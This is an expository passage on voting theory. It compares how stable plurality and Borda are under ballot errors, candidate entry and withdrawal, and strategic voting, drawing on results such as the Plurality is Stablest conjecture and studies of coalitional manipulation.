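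Stability doesn't make a rule good. *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* points out that electing the candidate with fewer votes is exactly as stable as electing the one with more.

The Plurality is Stablest conjecture extends the theorem to three or more candidates. According to the conjecture, if each voter names one candidate, plurality is the most stable rule that satisfies the same assumptions. Subhash Khot, Guy Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell proposed it in the mid-2000s while studying the limits of fast algorithms.

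Isaksson and Mossel showed that the conjecture is equivalent to a geometric one. Each rule divides the space of possible vote totals into regions, one for each winner, like the 120-degree sectors described earlier for plurality with three candidates. Errors move the point that represents the totals, and under the most stable rule, that point is least likely to leave its region.

Mathematicians have proved the three-candidate case for a growing range of errors. Heilman and Tarter (2020), in *Three Candidate Plurality is Stablest for Small Correlations*, proved it for correlations just above zero, where random ballots replace almost all the originals. *Three Candidate Plurality is Stablest for Correlations at most 1/10* (2023) extended the proof to elections in which at least 90% of ballots are replaced. In August 2026, Heilman extended it to correlations up to 2/5, where at least 60% are replaced.

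The 2026 proof uses Heilman and Tarter's work to reduce the problem to regions in a plane. It then rearranges the regions so that each occupies a single arc on every circle around the centre. Heilman verified the remaining inequality numerically, with a separate argument for points far from the centre. When random ballots replace 60% of the originals, plurality elects the same candidate 48.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for two unrelated elections. No other rule that satisfies the theorem's assumptions can do noticeably better.

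The result also settled a question in computer science by showing that no fast algorithm for dividing a network into three groups can have a better guarantee than the best known one, unless fast methods exist for all NP-complete problems. Heilman's paper had to assume the Unique Games Conjecture, a widely used hypothesis about hard problems, but *On the Propeller Conjecture* (Heilman, 2026) notes that OpenAI has since proved it.

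The three-candidate geometric conjecture is still open for the cases that matter most in voting. Among positive correlations, the proof covers only those up to 0.4, but if 1% of ballots contain errors, the correlation is 0.99. Heilman wrote in October 2026 that mathematicians had verified the conjecture for "a majority of correlation parameters", but that majority includes negative correlations, where the faulty machine tends to avoid the voter's original choice.

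Heilman's 2021 survey reports a partial result for very light noise. When errors are rare, they matter only near the boundaries between regions, so the best regions have the smallest possible boundaries, much like soap bubbles. Still, the August 2026 paper treats the problem as unsolved for correlations above 2/5, and describes a proof for a correlation of 0.615 as difficult with present methods.

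The conjecture also remains largely open for four or more candidates. With four, the circles in the proof become spheres, and nobody knows how to rearrange four regions on a sphere as the proof requires. The conjecture is false when candidates have unequal chances of winning, so it can't support a claim about elections with a clear favourite.

### Heilman's conjecture about Borda

If the plurality conjecture is true, no rule for ranked ballots can be more stable under ballot replacement than plurality, even though plurality ignores everything below first place. *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* (Heilman, 2022) therefore adds the condition that the rule must never elect a Condorcet loser.

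According to *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (2026), Peter Fishburn and William Gehrlein showed in 1976 that Borda is the only scoring rule that meets this condition. Other kinds of rule, such as instant runoff voting, meet it too. Heilman conjectured that Borda is the most stable of the rules that meet the condition, give every candidate the same chance and give each voter little influence.

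The plurality conjecture implies this one. If the plurality conjecture is true, no rule that satisfies the basic assumptions can be more stable than plurality, even if it uses ranked ballots. In a large electorate, Borda is as stable as plurality, as the calculation in the next part shows. Borda also meets the extra condition, so no other rule that meets it could be more stable than Borda.

Combined with the August 2026 proof, this argument establishes Heilman's Borda conjecture for three candidates when random rankings replace at least 60% of the ballots. For lighter errors, the evidence comes from simulations. *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* reports these rates at which the winner changed with three candidates:

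| Ballots corrupted | Plurality | Borda | Kemeny | Instant runoff | Copeland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 6.6% | 6.6% | 7.1% | 7.8% | 11.7% |
| 5% | 14.9% | 15.0% | 15.4% | 16.2% | 18.8% |
| 10% | 20.9% | 21.4% | 21.5% | 22.5% | 24.3% |

Heilman had expected instant runoff to be the most stable rule that never elects a Condorcet loser, but Borda was more stable at every error rate. With four candidates and 1% of ballots corrupted, the winner changed 7.8% of the time under plurality and 8.4% under Borda. With 5% corrupted, the winner changed 17.7% of the time under both rules.

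None of this makes Borda more stable than plurality. Borda comes first in the conjecture only because the extra condition excludes other rules that are just as stable. For example, a three-candidate rule that gives 1 point for a first place and 0.49 for a second, instead of Borda's 0.5, is equally stable under ballot replacement. It is excluded because it can elect a Condorcet loser, but it probably does so very rarely, since *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* shows that with 101 voters, such results become less likely as a rule gets closer to Borda. If the condition were instead that the rule must elect the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, Borda would be excluded too, and Heilman has no guess about which rule would be the most stable.

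### Why replaced ballots affect every scoring rule equally

Under impartial culture, plurality and Borda are equally stable when an error replaces a ballot with a new random one with probability ε. Let X be the points that one ballot gives a candidate, minus the average for that rule, and let Y be the same quantity after the possible error. Y equals X with probability 1 − ε and is otherwise independent of X, so the average of X × Y is 1 − ε times the variance of X. Since X and Y have the same variance, their correlation is 1 − ε, whatever points the rule gives.

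Voters and errors are independent, so a candidate's old and new totals have the same correlation as the candidate's old and new points on one ballot. All candidates are interchangeable in this model, so after rescaling the scores, the relation between one candidate's total and another's is the same for every scoring rule. In a large electorate, the chance that the winner changes depends only on ε and the number of candidates.

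For three candidates, the agreement formula from the comparison of plurality and Borda winners gives this chance, with ρ = 1 − ε. At ε = 1%, it is 6.7%, close to the 6.6% in Heilman's simulations. Heilman proved that this chance is the same for plurality and Borda, but the calculation applies to any scoring rule. Replacing a ballot can change Borda totals more than first-place counts, but Borda totals also vary more between random elections, and the two effects cancel exactly.

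Heilman adds that one could also corrupt a ballot by exchanging two randomly chosen candidates, and that this leads to an equivalent problem with a different error rate. For scoring rules, the conversion is easy to find. If an exchange occurs on a share p of the ballots, it moves a given candidate with probability 2p/m. That candidate is then equally likely to land in any of the other m−1 places, where the average of the centred points is −X/(m−1). The correlation is

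1 − 2p/m − 2p/(m(m−1)) = 1 − 2p/(m−1)

for every scoring rule. With three candidates, this is simply 1 − p, so exchanging two random candidates does as much damage as replacing the entire ballot. With ten, it reduces the correlation by only 2/9 as much.

Suppose each voter in a pairwise survey compares every pair of candidates, and coin tosses replace a small share p of the answers. The correlation between the old and new Borda scores is then about 1 − 3p/(m+1). With ten candidates, the correlation falls by about 0.27p, compared with p for replaced ballots, because a voter's separate errors partly cancel out. Heilman's survey suggests that electing the candidate who wins the most comparisons may be the most stable method for this kind of error. Plurality cannot be applied directly, because the corrupted answers can be circular and leave a voter without a first choice.

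### Why adjacent swaps favour Borda

Now suppose that a share p of the ballots each have one adjacent pair, chosen at random, in the wrong order. Plurality is affected only if the pair holds the top two places, which is true of one adjacent pair in m−1. A candidate is therefore first both before and after the error with probability

(1/m) × (1 − p/(m−1)).

Subtracting 1/m² gives the covariance of the old and new first-place counts on one ballot. Dividing by the variance, (m−1)/m², gives the correlation:

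plurality correlation = 1 − pm/(m−1)².

Under Borda, every adjacent swap takes one point from one candidate and gives one to another. A given candidate is one of these two with probability 2/m, so the average squared change in that candidate's points is 2p/m. The old and new points have the same variance, (m²−1)/12. Dividing the average squared change by twice this variance gives the loss of correlation, so

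Borda correlation = 1 − 12p/(m(m²−1)).

With three candidates and p = 0.1, the correlations are 1 − 0.3/4 = 0.925 for plurality and 1 − 1.2/24 = 0.95 for Borda. According to the three-candidate formula, the winner changes in about 18% of large elections under plurality and 15% under Borda.

Borda's advantage grows with the number of candidates. With ten candidates, plurality loses about 0.123p of its correlation and Borda about 0.012p, a tenfold difference. When errors are rare, the chance of a different winner grows with the square root of the lost correlation, so plurality winners change about 3.2 times as often as Borda winners. That ratio is 1.5 with four candidates and 6.1 with twenty.

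Swapping two adjacent candidates changes their Borda scores only slightly, wherever in the ranking the swap happens. Plurality gives points only for first place, so most swaps have no effect on it, but swapping the top two candidates transfers an entire first-place vote.

The same method can compare any set of points. The loss of correlation for a scoring rule is p/(m−1) times

(the sum of the squared steps between adjacent places) / (the sum of the squared deviations from the average points).

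With three candidates, Borda has the smallest possible loss, so it is the most stable scoring rule for random adjacent swaps. With more candidates, a rule with smaller point differences between adjacent ranks near the top and bottom, and larger ones in the middle, is slightly better. With ten candidates, the best possible scoring rule changes the winner only about 5% less often than Borda does.

Unlike replaced ballots, adjacent swaps can also defeat a clear leader in a large electorate. In the enlarged 62-voter election, A has 200,000 first places and no second places, while D has 170,000 first places and 350,000 second places. If 30% of ballots have one random adjacent swap, a tenth of all ballots have their top two candidates exchanged. A then expects 180,000 first places and D expects

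170,000 × 0.9 + 350,000 × 0.1 = 188,000.

Under plurality, D overtakes A once swaps affect more than about 24% of the ballots, but A would stay ahead if errors replaced the same share of whole ballots. Under Borda, D remains the expected winner even if every ballot has a swap.

### When errors affect mainly the lower places

Random adjacent swaps are as likely to affect the last two places as the first two. Real voters, however, may choose a favourite carefully and put little effort into the rest of the ranking, and errors below first place never affect plurality.

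Suppose that a share t of the adjacent swaps involve the top two places. Plurality loses ptm/(m−1) of its correlation. Borda's loss is the same as before, because every adjacent swap moves one point between two candidates, wherever it occurs. Borda is more stable than plurality only if t is greater than

12/(m²(m+1)).

Plurality is more stable than Borda when t, the share of adjacent swaps that exchange a voter's top two candidates, is below 33% for three candidates, 15% for four and 1.1% for ten. If the swaps are random, t is 50%, 33% and 11%, so Borda is more stable in all three cases. For plurality to be more stable, voters need to be only moderately more careful about their first choice when there are three candidates, but must almost never confuse their top two when there are ten.

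Larger errors below first place can do Borda much more damage. Suppose a share q of voters name their true favourite but rank everyone else at random. Earlier, the correlation between plurality and Borda scores was √(3/(m+1)), so first places account for 3/(m+1) of the variation in Borda scores. Only the rest is lost on the affected ballots, so the correlation between the old and new Borda scores is

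1 − q(m−2)/(m+1).

The plurality winner never changes, but with three candidates and q = 10%, the Borda winner changes in about 10.5% of large elections. With ten candidates, the loss of correlation is 8/11, or 73%, of what it would be if random rankings replaced those ballots completely. An organisation that wants to elect the Borda winner therefore has a reason to improve the lower rankings or to treat close results with caution.

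### One random swap in the least favourable election

A rule that is stable in most elections can still have some where almost any error changes the winner. Procaccia and colleagues studied these worst cases by swapping a randomly chosen adjacent pair on a randomly chosen voter's ballot. They define a rule's robustness as the lowest probability, across all elections, that the winner stays the same after the swap.

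Under plurality, only one of the m−1 possible swaps on each ballot can matter, so the winner stays the same with probability at least

(m−2)/(m−1).

Plurality's guaranteed robustness is 50% with three candidates and 89% with ten. Borda has no such guarantee, because every swap changes two candidates' scores. Procaccia and colleagues prove only a lower bound of 0 for Borda. They also show that if the number of voters is a multiple of the number of candidates, m, Borda's robustness is at most 1/m, or 10% with ten candidates.

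Their example for Borda is a cycle with three voters, whose ballots are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each candidate has 3 Borda points, and A is assumed to win ties. Of the six possible swaps of adjacent candidates, two move A up and leave A as the winner. The other four move B or C up and make that candidate the winner. Under plurality, the same ballots also produce a three-way tie, but A still wins after four of the six swaps, because three don't involve a first place and one gives A an extra first place.

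For other scoring rules, robustness depends on a, the number of the m−1 steps between adjacent places at which the points change. It is at least (m−1−a)/(m−1), and at most (m−a)/m when the number of voters is a multiple of m. Suppose each voter has a full ranking of ten candidates but lists only the top three. Under any of the three conventions for scoring short ballots, a is 3, so the robustness is between 67% and 70%. Short ballots are more robust than full Borda rankings because most swaps are between unlisted candidates and don't change the points.

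The measure gives most weight to elections that are already tied or nearly tied. One adjacent swap can reduce a lead by at most two first places or two Borda points, so a winner ahead by three or more will still win after any single swap. In the 62-voter election, this applies to both A under plurality and D under Borda. The guarantee for plurality also weakens quickly as errors accumulate. For k random swaps, Procaccia and colleagues prove that the chance of keeping the winner is at least the one-swap guarantee raised to the power k. With ten candidates, this lower bound falls below one half after six swaps, even in an electorate of millions. They recognised that worst-case analysis is limited when there are many errors and called for a study of average cases.

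Such a study can start with a single swap under impartial culture. The swap changes the gap between two given candidates by an average of 4/(m(m−1)) first places under plurality and 4/m points under Borda, ignoring the direction of the change. The usual size of the gap between them is proportional to √(2/m) under plurality and √(m(m+1)/6) under Borda. Dividing the average change by the usual gap shows that in a large electorate, a single swap changes the Borda winner

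(m−1)√12 / (m√(m+1))

times as often as the plurality winner. With three candidates, this ratio is 1.15. With 10,000 voters, for example, the swap changes about 0.49% of plurality winners and 0.56% of Borda winners. Borda is slightly less stable with up to eight candidates and slightly more stable with nine or more. Most of the large gap in the worst-case results therefore disappears in an average election.

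With three candidates, plurality is slightly more stable against one adjacent swap, but Borda is more stable when swaps affect 10% of the ballots. The number of errors matters because many random changes partly cancel out. The effect of a single swap depends on the average size of the change it makes, while the combined effect of many swaps depends on the average squared size, which gives large changes more weight. Half of the swaps on three-candidate ballots don't change plurality scores, but the other half change them by a large amount compared with the usual gap between candidates. Swaps change Borda scores more often, but by less relative to the usual Borda gap.

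## Stability when candidates enter or leave and when voters act strategically

A winner can also lose because the list of candidates changes or because voters deliberately misstate their preferences. Similar candidates can split the vote under plurality, while a candidate can gain under Borda when similar candidates whom voters rank lower also run. Studies disagree about which rule strategic voters can exploit more easily, largely because they measure different things.

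### Similar candidates split the vote under plurality

Suppose five of nine voters prefer A to B, so A wins a two-way election by 5 votes to 4. Another candidate, A2, with similar views to A's, then enters. Three of the five voters rank A first and the other two rank A2 first. B now wins under plurality with 4 votes, against 3 for A and 2 for A2, although five voters rank B last. If B's supporters rank the candidates B-A-A2, the Borda count still elects A, with 12 points to B's 8 and A2's 7.

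*A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (2022) defines a "spoiler" as a losing candidate whose removal would change the winner. In that election, Sarah Palin was a spoiler under instant runoff voting, because Nick Begich would have beaten the winner, Mary Peltola, in a two-way contest. Peltola also had the most first-place votes, so Palin would have been a spoiler under plurality too. Borda would have elected Begich with or without Palin.

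In the 62-voter election, every losing candidate is a spoiler under plurality. If B withdraws, its ten supporters move to C, who beats A by 25 votes to 20. If C withdraws, D wins with 32, and if D withdraws, C wins with 32. D remains the Borda winner no matter which rival withdraws.

### Inferior copies help a candidate under Borda

Under Borda, a candidate whom no voter ranks first can change the winner. In the five-voter example, with three A-B-C ballots and two B-C-A ballots, B beats A only because C is running, although every voter ranks C below B. C does not affect the plurality result because no voter ranks C first.

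Nehring argues that enough such candidates can make any Pareto-efficient candidate the Borda winner. A candidate is Pareto-efficient if no rival is better in every voter's opinion. Suppose k slightly inferior copies of x enter, and every voter ranks them directly below x. Then x gains k points on every ballot, while a rival y gains k points only on ballots that rank y above x. The copies therefore improve x's position relative to y by

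k × N(x, y),

where N(x, y) is the number of voters who prefer x to y. At least one voter prefers x to each rival, so x overtakes them all if k is large enough.

Adding nine copies of B is enough to elect B in the 62-voter election, where B originally has the lowest Borda score. B's score rises from 45 to 603, and D's from 131 to 599. Nine copies of the losing candidate can also overturn a 90% majority in a two-candidate election.

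Nehring considers two ways to interpret the copies. If they are obviously inferior versions of x, such as the same project with a few pennies thrown away, they give no new evidence about whether x is better than y. If they are unrelated proposals, x's better results against them might be slight evidence in its favour, but he finds it implausible that this evidence should outweigh any majority, however large. This is a strong objection to Borda where someone can add proposals freely, but it matters less if the list of candidates is fixed.

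### Weighting rivals by their first places

Nehring's remedy keeps Borda's head-to-head comparisons but gives more weight to rivals with more first places. Under his "plurality-weighted Borda rule", the score of x is the sum, over all rivals y, of

(y's share of first places) × (x's majority margin over y).

A candidate whom no voter ranks first has no weight. In the five-voter example, C drops out of the comparison and A wins. In the 62-voter election, D wins with or without the nine copies of B.

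The rule needs the first-place counts and the head-to-head totals for every pair of candidates. Complete rankings provide both, but so would a survey that asks some voters to name their favourite and others to compare pairs, as long as both samples represent the electorate.

The remedy has drawbacks, as an example with nine voters shows. Five rank the candidates A-B-C, two rank them B-C-A and two rank them C-B-A. If the weights are numbers of first places instead of shares, the scores are 4 for A, 5 for B and −15 for C. B wins, although a majority ranks A first. B and C are adjacent on every ballot, yet removing C would make A the winner, so similar candidates can still affect the result.

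The rule also violates monotonicity, the principle that a winner should not lose by moving up on some ballots. If C's two supporters move B, the original winner, to first place, C loses its weight and A wins. Nehring accepts this because the change also alters how much comparisons with C matter. He does not claim that his weights are ideal, and anyone who considers monotonicity essential has reason to reject them.

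### How often the order survives a withdrawal

William Gehrlein and Peter Fishburn calculated in 1980 how often the order of three candidates stays the same after a fourth withdraws. Kamwa and Merlin (2014), in *Scoring Rules over Subsets of Alternatives*, extended their work to every possible new order. These are the averages for large electorates under impartial culture:

| Result after a withdrawal | Plurality | Borda |
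| --- | --- | --- |
| The other three keep their order | 58.9% | 78.0% |
| The other three reverse their order | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| The winner stays first after a loser withdraws | 78.2% | 89.8% |
| The winner falls to last after a loser withdraws | 3.7% | 0.8% |

The winner is most likely to stay first when the runner-up withdraws, because the remaining rivals are further behind. The winner then stays first 96.7% of the time under Borda and 87.4% under plurality, compared with 85.8% and 72.0% when the last-placed candidate withdraws.

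The same calculations apply to a committee of the two highest-scoring candidates. If the top member resigns and officials recount the ballots without that person, the candidate who originally came third fails to get a seat 21.2% of the time under plurality and 12.3% under Borda. An organisation can avoid the discrepancy by deciding in advance whether to recount or promote the next candidate.

Kamwa and Merlin also describe theorems by Saari about which inconsistencies are possible. Under plurality, any ranking of all the candidates can occur together with any ranking of each smaller group. Borda rules out some combinations. For example, a candidate who comes first in every group of three cannot come last among all four.

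Borda still allows serious inconsistencies. In an example with 102 voters, the order is A, D, C, B under every scoring rule, but if B withdraws, the order of the others reverses to C, D, A. Borda does better on average, but the averages cover close elections between unrelated candidates, so they do not measure how often someone could benefit from adding copies of a candidate.

### Deserting a favourite and burying a rival

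Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that with three or more possible winners, every voting rule except a dictatorship sometimes gives a voter a reason to vote insincerely. The usual tactic under plurality is to abandon a favourite who cannot win, while under Borda it is to "bury" a strong rival by ranking it last. Both tactics are possible in the 62-voter election.

Under plurality, A leads D by 20 votes to 17, and B, with only 10, has no realistic chance of winning. B's supporters rank the candidates B-C-D-A, so they prefer D to A. If four of them vote for D instead of B, D wins by 21 to 20.

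Under Borda, D leads C by 131 points to 119. C's 15 supporters rank the candidates C-D-B-A. If seven of them submit C-B-A-D instead, D loses 14 points and C wins by 119 to 117. Short ballots can have a similar effect under some of the scoring conventions described earlier.

Burying can backfire. If five of A's supporters, whose true ranking is A-D-C-B, bury D by submitting A-C-B-D, C wins by 124 points to 121, even though these voters prefer D to C. The danger is greater when both leading camps use the tactic. If all 15 of C's supporters bury D and all 17 of D's supporters bury C by submitting D-A-B-C, C's supporters help elect A, the candidate they like least. A wins with 109 points, ahead of D with 101 and C with 85.

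Strategic voting doesn't always produce a worse winner. In the plurality case above, it elects D, the Condorcet winner. In the five-voter example, two of A's supporters could elect A, the majority's first choice, by burying B. Borda reportedly said that his method was "intended for only honest men". *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) quotes the remark from a later history.

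### How often a small group can change the result

Saari, in *Susceptibility to manipulation*, asked in 1990 how often a small group could reverse the order of two chosen candidates if everyone else voted sincerely. He assumed that:

- every possible vote count is equally likely
- every pair of candidates is equally likely to be the target
- the manipulators are equally likely to have any ranking that gives them a useful tactic, and they choose the most effective ballot.

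Saari concluded that Borda is the scoring rule least susceptible to strategic voting when there are three candidates. With four, the least susceptible rule gives one point to each of a voter's top two candidates, although Borda is close. Plurality is among the most susceptible rules for any number of candidates. He acknowledged that an insincere ballot can have a larger effect under Borda, but argued that fewer elections are close enough under Borda for such a ballot to change the result.

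A direct calculation contradicts the three-candidate result. Suppose a first place earns 2 points under both rules, while a second place earns 1 point under Borda and none under plurality, and the manipulators want to help A against B. Under Borda, an A-B-C voter can gain A one point relative to B by ranking B last, and a C-A-B voter can do the same by ranking A first. Under plurality, the A-B-C voter can gain nothing and the C-A-B voter can gain two points. The average gain is one point under both rules, so the rule with more near-ties is more susceptible to manipulation.

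If every vote count is equally likely, the average gap per ballot between A and B has a probability density at zero of 25/36 under Borda and 5/8 under plurality. Borda is therefore about 11% more susceptible by Saari's measure. In his proof, Saari calculates the volume of the set of tied profiles from its corner points but omits some of them. His results for more candidates rely on the same method, so they need checking too.

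Saari rightly warned that whether plurality or Borda is more open to strategic voting depends on who votes strategically. If the only strategic voters are those whose favourite is one of the two contenders, plurality gives them no useful tactic, while Borda lets them bury the other contender by ranking it below candidates they like less.

Borda does better on a different measure, the size of the smallest coalition that could change the winner. Pritchard and Wilson (2009) calculated this size under impartial culture in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*. They chose the voters who could have the most effect, while Saari averaged over all voters with a useful tactic. Under plurality, a coalition's organiser can recruit only supporters of losing candidates, each of whom can give the runner-up one extra vote.

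Pritchard and Wilson proved that plurality is easier to manipulate than Borda in this sense for any number of candidates. Their formulas imply that, in a large electorate, the coalition has to be

m√(m+1) / ((m−2)√12)

times as large under Borda. This ratio is 1.73 with three candidates and 1.29 with four, and it never falls below about 1.14. With three candidates and 10,000 voters, elections in this model are usually so close that the average coalition is only about 49 voters under plurality and 85 under Borda.

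### Large coalitions and elections with a clear leader

Borda does much worse if the coalition can be large. Suppose three voters rank the candidates A-B-C and two rank them B-A-C. Sincere ballots give A 8 Borda points and B 7. If both of B's supporters bury A by voting B-C-A, B wins by 7 points to 6. The ballots are then identical to those in the five-voter example, so nobody could tell from them whether B's supporters were sincere. Under plurality, B's supporters could not defeat A, who has a majority of the first places.

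Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, measured how often some group of any size could elect a candidate whom all its members prefer to the sincere winner. In his main model, each voter holds one common ranking with probability θ and otherwise draws a ranking at random. In a large electorate, manipulation is almost always possible when θ is below a threshold and almost never possible above it. The thresholds are

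- (m−2)/(3m−2) for plurality
- (m−2)/(m+1) for Borda.

A higher threshold means voters must agree more before the winner is safe. With three candidates, the thresholds are 14% for plurality and 25% for Borda. With ten, they are 29% and 73%.

Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, derived the plurality threshold by comparing two shares of the voters. The favourite's expected share of first places is θ + (1−θ)/m. A share (1−θ)/2 of the voters prefer any given rival to the favourite, and if they all vote for that rival, the rival wins whenever their share is larger than the favourite's.

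Durand (2026) also tested the model on Netflix film ratings and ballots from political elections. Manipulation was possible much less often in the political elections, but the order of the rules by vulnerability closely matched the model's in both data sets, with Borda more vulnerable than plurality. In the Netflix data, Borda's vulnerability grew with the number of candidates. These figures count opportunities for manipulation, not actual attempts. They also assume that other voters do not respond, although a large coalition would be hard to organise in secret.

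Plurality also resists some manipulation by coalitions that cannot predict the other votes. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) proves that a coalition of fewer than half the voters has no "obvious" manipulation under plurality, because the remaining voters could elect any candidate by all voting for that candidate.

### What a single voter can gain

One voter rarely changes the result of a large election, so individual manipulation matters mainly in committees. In *The vulnerability of point-voting schemes to preference variation and strategic manipulation*, Nitzan (1985) found that Borda is more vulnerable to such manipulation than plurality when the number of voters is small enough, but not in general.

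Holliday and colleagues studied committees of 5 to 21 voters choosing among 3 to 6 candidates. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks to choose a ballot for one voter who had only limited information about the other voters. They measured how much that voter gained on average from voting strategically, as a share of the difference in value to the voter between the best and worst candidates. This average includes losses when a strategic vote backfires, and it gives more weight to large gains than to small ones.

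Both plurality and Borda were highly manipulable, Borda especially so. The networks could manipulate Borda profitably when they knew only which candidate would win each head-to-head vote, and they gained more when they also knew the sizes of the majorities. A poll of first choices was much less useful. With six candidates, it was enough to manipulate plurality but barely enough, if at all, to manipulate Borda.
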